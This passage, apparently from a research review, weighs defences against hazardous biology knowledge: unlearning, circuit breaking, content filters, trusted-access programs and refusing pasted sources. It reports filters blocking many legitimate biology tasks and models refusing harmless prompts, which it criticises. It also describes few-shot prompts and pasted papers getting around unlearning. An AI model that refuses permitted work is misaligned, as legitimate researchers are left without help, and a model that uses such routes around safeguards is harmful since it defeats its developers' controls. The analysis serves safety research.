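| Unfiltered, both techniques | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 51.9 |
| Filtered | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 |
| Filtered, circuit breaking | 25.5 | 26.8 | 41.5 | 53.6 |
| Filtered, both techniques | 30.0 | 23.9 | 43.5 | 56.0 |

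On the cloze questions, the filtered model was already close to chance, and circuit breaking made no difference. On the multiple-choice questions, which a model can partly answer by comparing the options, circuit breaking lowered the filtered model's score from 34.0 to 25.5 percent. The filtered model had little specialist knowledge left to remove, so circuit breaking probably disrupted its use of general biology and of clues in the options. This would also explain circuit breaking's advantage with solved examples, which can help a model exploit such clues.

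Examples in a prompt are better at eliciting behavior that needs no specialist facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content, and found them vulnerable to few-shot prompts. They suspect that filtering works best against precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require such knowledge.

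The loss of general ability was modest on these benchmarks. Circuit breaking alone lowered MMLU by 1.3 points on the unfiltered model and 3.4 on the filtered one. It changed LAMBADA scores by about a point or less, so the models could still read ordinary passages. The unfiltered model lost five points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, but less than one when latent adversarial training was included. The increases on LAMBADA are hard to interpret, because the score also varied by several points between models that differed only in how strictly their data was filtered.

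### Could a model learn to refuse when the answer is attached?

None of these methods trains a model directly on the situation it is meant to resist, a question about the removed subject with the answer attached. No defense published in 2026 seems to do so either. Diamant and colleagues and Lin and colleagues use context only to test unlearning. The closest method is *DUET* (2026), which trains a model to imitate a copy of itself prompted to avoid the forbidden material. This is meant to make the prompt's effect permanent, since a user can remove or override an instruction. The context used in training is therefore guidance on what to avoid rather than the removed knowledge.

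Such a defense would be easy to write down. Peng and colleagues' context term rewards an unlearned model for answering as the original would when the prompt supplies the answer. A developer could keep the same pairs of question $q$ and context $c$ but reward a refusal $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(q,c)\in F}\log \pi_\theta(r\mid q,c)$$

Getting the refusal to generalize would be harder. When Peng and colleagues trained RMU models to use supplied answers, the skill carried over only partly to noisier paragraphs, and a refusal learned from clean contexts could have the same problem. Training would also need harmless questions with harmless passages, or the model might learn to refuse whenever a prompt contains a source text.

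### Filters on prompts and answers

A content filter is usually a separate classifier. It processes the pasted passage, so it can act on supplied knowledge whether or not the main model has learned it. Shumailov and colleagues describe filtering as a continuous process, since new prompts can always bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues expect filters to stop many attempts but not all.

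Filters also block legitimate work. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports a test of freely available filters on 40 legitimate biology tasks. Llama Guard 4, the most accurate overall, blocked 22, Qwen3Guard blocked 14, and WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard blocked 11 each. These rates are only a rough guide, because they come from a small test in a company's blog post and the tasks may have been unusually close to harmful ones.

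False alarms matter a great deal when harmful requests are rare. If a share $p$ of prompts is harmful, and a filter catches a share $s$ of those but also blocks a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then the chance that a blocked prompt was harmful is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose that one biology prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90 percent of those. With a false-alarm rate of 27.5 percent, the lowest of the four rates above, only about one blocked prompt in 300 would be harmful. If the false-alarm rate were 1 percent, about one in 12 would be.

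A developer may be able to reduce false alarms without letting more harmful requests through. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tests this with BioTIER, a set of 542 expert-written prompts. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) sorts the prompts into three groups: harmless biology that should be open to everyone, riskier research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and the highest-risk topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that refusals varied greatly between models and that a model could become safer without refusing more harmless prompts.

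The same model's responses can also change over time. SecureBio tracked models from ten developers on BioTIER between October 6 and November 5, 2026. Most scores hardly changed, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37 to 57 percent. BioTIER sorts prompts by risk, not by whether they include a source text, so these scores are only indirect evidence about pasted documents. But a model that often refuses harmless biology questions is unlikely to be reliable for reading biology papers.

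### Access for trusted users

A filter can recognize a document but usually can't determine why someone wants help with it, so trusted-access programs check the user. Organizations applying through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* are asked to describe themselves and their intended use before they get fuller access for biology. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports a similar arrangement for a specialized model, which OpenAI offered first to selected business customers. To qualify, they had to be doing legitimate research aimed at improving human health and have strong security controls.

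In describing its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The program is meant to address this problem, but only for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. An independent researcher or a student with the same question about the same paper would have to use the ordinary version.

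O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could instead keep the sensitive knowledge outside the model, in a database for trusted users. Someone who stole the weights wouldn't get the database, and the company could withdraw one person's access without retraining anything. The open-book results suggest this could work, since filtered models perform almost as well as unfiltered ones, at least when the right abstract is already in the prompt.

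Restricting the database doesn't stop an unapproved user from pasting in a paper, so the company would still need filters on ordinary accounts. Circuit breaking would stop the model from using the pasted paper, but it would defeat the purpose of the database, because the model would scramble the material for approved users too. To avoid that, the company would have to run two versions of the model or switch the adapters off for approved users. None of these measures works once the weights are public.

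### Should an unlearned model be able to use supplied knowledge?

The two camps want different behavior from the same test. Let $q$ be a question about the removed subject and $c$ a text that answers it. Peng and colleagues want the unlearned model $U$ to use the text much as a never-trained model $N$ would. Someone guarding a hazardous subject wants the text to make no difference:

$$U(q,c)\approx N(q,c)\qquad\text{or}\qquad U(q,c)\approx N(q)$$

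RMU's score of zero when the prompt supplied TOFU's answers is the worst possible result by the first standard and nearly ideal by the second. A perfectly filtered model would meet the first standard but fail the second, so blocking supplied knowledge requires more than forgetting. Some descriptions of robust unlearning don't clearly separate the two standards. Diamant and colleagues write that if a model has truly unlearned something, no method should be able to recover it. That requirement is reasonable when the prompt contains hints or solved questions, but if it contains the answer, even a model that never learned the subject would fail to meet it.

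The case for blocking is that developers who build safeguards against hazardous knowledge care about what the model can help people do, wherever the knowledge comes from. Search tools make blocking more urgent because they can put relevant text in the prompt without the user having to find it. Like Shumailov and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues call for methods that stop models from reasoning about unwanted knowledge, and they also want these methods to withstand tampering.

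For personal records and books, Peng and colleagues have the better argument. Deleting a patient's file from a model's weights protects the patient from strangers who might extract it, but it doesn't help the patient if the model then garbles the same file when the patient pastes it in and asks what a test result means. The error can also be hard to notice, as when an unlearned model said Hina Ameen grew up in Tokyo instead of Karachi. If the model refused to answer, the user would at least know to look elsewhere.

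Blocking hinders legitimate work even on hazardous subjects. The abstracts in the open-book test came from published papers, and those with the most reason to ask about such papers include doctors, biosafety officers and officials who write the rules for this research. A model that can't read the abstracts can't help them summarize new findings or check whether a news report described a study correctly.

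In principle, a developer could weigh this cost against the harm prevented. If $p$ is the share of requests from people who would misuse the answer, $H$ the extra harm the model's help would cause in such a case, and $B$ the benefit to a legitimate user, then blocking is worthwhile when

$$pH>(1-p)B$$

For someone's own medical records, $H$ is close to zero, so there is almost never reason to block. For the most dangerous subjects, $H$ could be so large that blocking makes sense even if misuse is very rare. But $H$ counts only the harm the model adds, which is probably small when the user already has the full answer. The open-book questions covered only that case, so they don't show whether circuit breaking would stop a model from combining several papers or filling in what they leave out, where its help could matter more.
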